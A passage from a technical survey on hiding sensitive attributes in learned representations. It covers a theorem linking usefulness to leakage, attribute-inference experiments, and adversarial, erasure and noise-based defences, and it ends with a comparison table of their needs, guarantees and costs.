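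where both attackers are the best possible, and $\gamma$ is now a limit on leakage. They measure usefulness in the same way, as the logarithm of the accuracy in predicting $y$ from $r$ divided by the majority baseline. The theorem says that usefulness can't exceed $\gamma$. If half of all reviews are positive and a classifier is right 90% of the time, its usefulness is $\log_2 1.8 \approx 0.85$. There must then be some attribute that the vector makes about 1.8 times as easy to guess, or more, even for an attacker who already knows the label.

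The proof assumes that inputs, labels and attributes each have finitely many possible values, and that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. The second assumption suits subjective labels such as "attractive", or labels with random errors. It fails if the input fully determines the label, in which case the encoder can output the label itself and reveal nothing more.

The theorem implies only that some attribute must leak. That attribute need not be gender or race, and may be an arbitrary grouping of inputs that nobody cares about. Zero leakage is also such a strict standard that, when labels are noisy, even a phone that sends only its prediction fails to meet it, because the prediction depends on the text in a way that the noisy label doesn't.

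Experiments by Stadler and colleagues make the result more worrying in practice. They trained face classifiers for 12 attributes, such as smiling, and used a random forest to infer the other attributes from each classifier's representation. For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the representation's usefulness for the task. They then used adversarial training to hide the attribute that leaked most. It leaked less, but each time another attribute's leakage exceeded the representation's usefulness, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

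They mention two ways to avoid the theorem, which are to use data in which the label is certain or to protect a narrower set of attributes. He and colleagues do the second by protecting one named attribute, which the theorem allows. Even then, in their work, hiding the attribute overall conflicts with hiding it within each diagnosis.

### Labels, and attributes nobody listed

To hide gender, a developer needs examples labelled with gender. Pairwise penalties, distribution matching and adversarial training need them during training, and erasure needs them to fit its function. A company that wants to hide its users' illnesses must first find out who is ill, at least for a sample. Rare combinations of attributes are also a problem because they leave few examples to learn from. Only 170 of the hospital's X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, which left He and colleagues about 100 examples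 to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In that group, a linear attacker did slightly better against their variant than against LEACE (AUC 0.65 compared with 0.61).

None of these methods can target an attribute the developer didn't think of, or one that never varies in the training data, like race in Song and Shmatikov's single-race training sets. Protecting such attributes requires limiting the information in the vectors in general, which adversarial generation and the $\beta$ term of the information penalty both try to do. Another approach is to add enough random noise to every vector to give *differential privacy*, a guarantee that any two inputs produce a given output with similar probability. This guarantee covers every attribute at once. Stadler and colleagues prove that differential privacy also satisfies their limit on leakage, so the same limit on usefulness applies to it.

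*CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021) tested noise and adversarial training on British Trustpilot reviews encoded with BERT. Adversarial training alone cut the attacker's F-score for age range from 0.21 to 0.10 without hurting the prediction of ratings. Noise alone cut it to 0.05, but lowered the F-score for ratings from 0.77 to 0.64. The 0.64 hardly varied between runs, so the classifier was probably giving every review the same rating. This isn't surprising, because the noise had a standard deviation of about 14, while the entries of the vectors it was added to lay between 0 and 1.

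Even that much noise gave less protection than its setting would normally provide. Plant and colleagues chose the amount of noise as if two vectors could differ by at most 1 in total. But two vectors of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by up to $n$, so the guarantee for the whole vector is $n$ times weaker.

### Needs, guarantees and costs

The results in the table come from different data and attackers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The guarantees for trained methods hold only if training reaches the exact minimum.

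| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Measured result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declustering, corrected sign | Attribute labels; training the encoder | Equal group averages, if groups are equal in size | Untagged reviews: privacy −0.1 to +2.2 points, accuracy −1.7 to +0.3 |
| Distribution matching | Attribute labels; enough examples of each group per batch | No attacker beats the baseline | Coloured digits: attacker 100% to 74%, no loss of accuracy |
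| Adversarial training | Attribute labels; a simulated attacker; careful tuning | Nothing against a new attacker | UTKFace: attacker 62% to 53%, accuracy −0.2 points; Twitter: 38% to 34%, accuracy −18 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | Attribute labels for a sample; no retraining of the encoder | No linear classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, on the data used to fit it | CelebA: linear attackers' AUC about 0.55, nonlinear 0.86 to 0.90; biographies: accuracy −2 points |
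| Nonlinear erasure (Obliviator) | Attribute labels for a sample; minutes to hours of computing; task labels help | No attacker beats the baseline, if HSIC with a suitable kernel reaches zero | Tweets, attacker cut to 55%: accuracy −0.9 points if balanced, −14.6 at the strongest correlation |
| Random noise | No attribute labels; a limit on the size of the vectors | A limit on what any attacker learns about any attribute | British reviews: F-score for ratings 0.77 to 0.64 |
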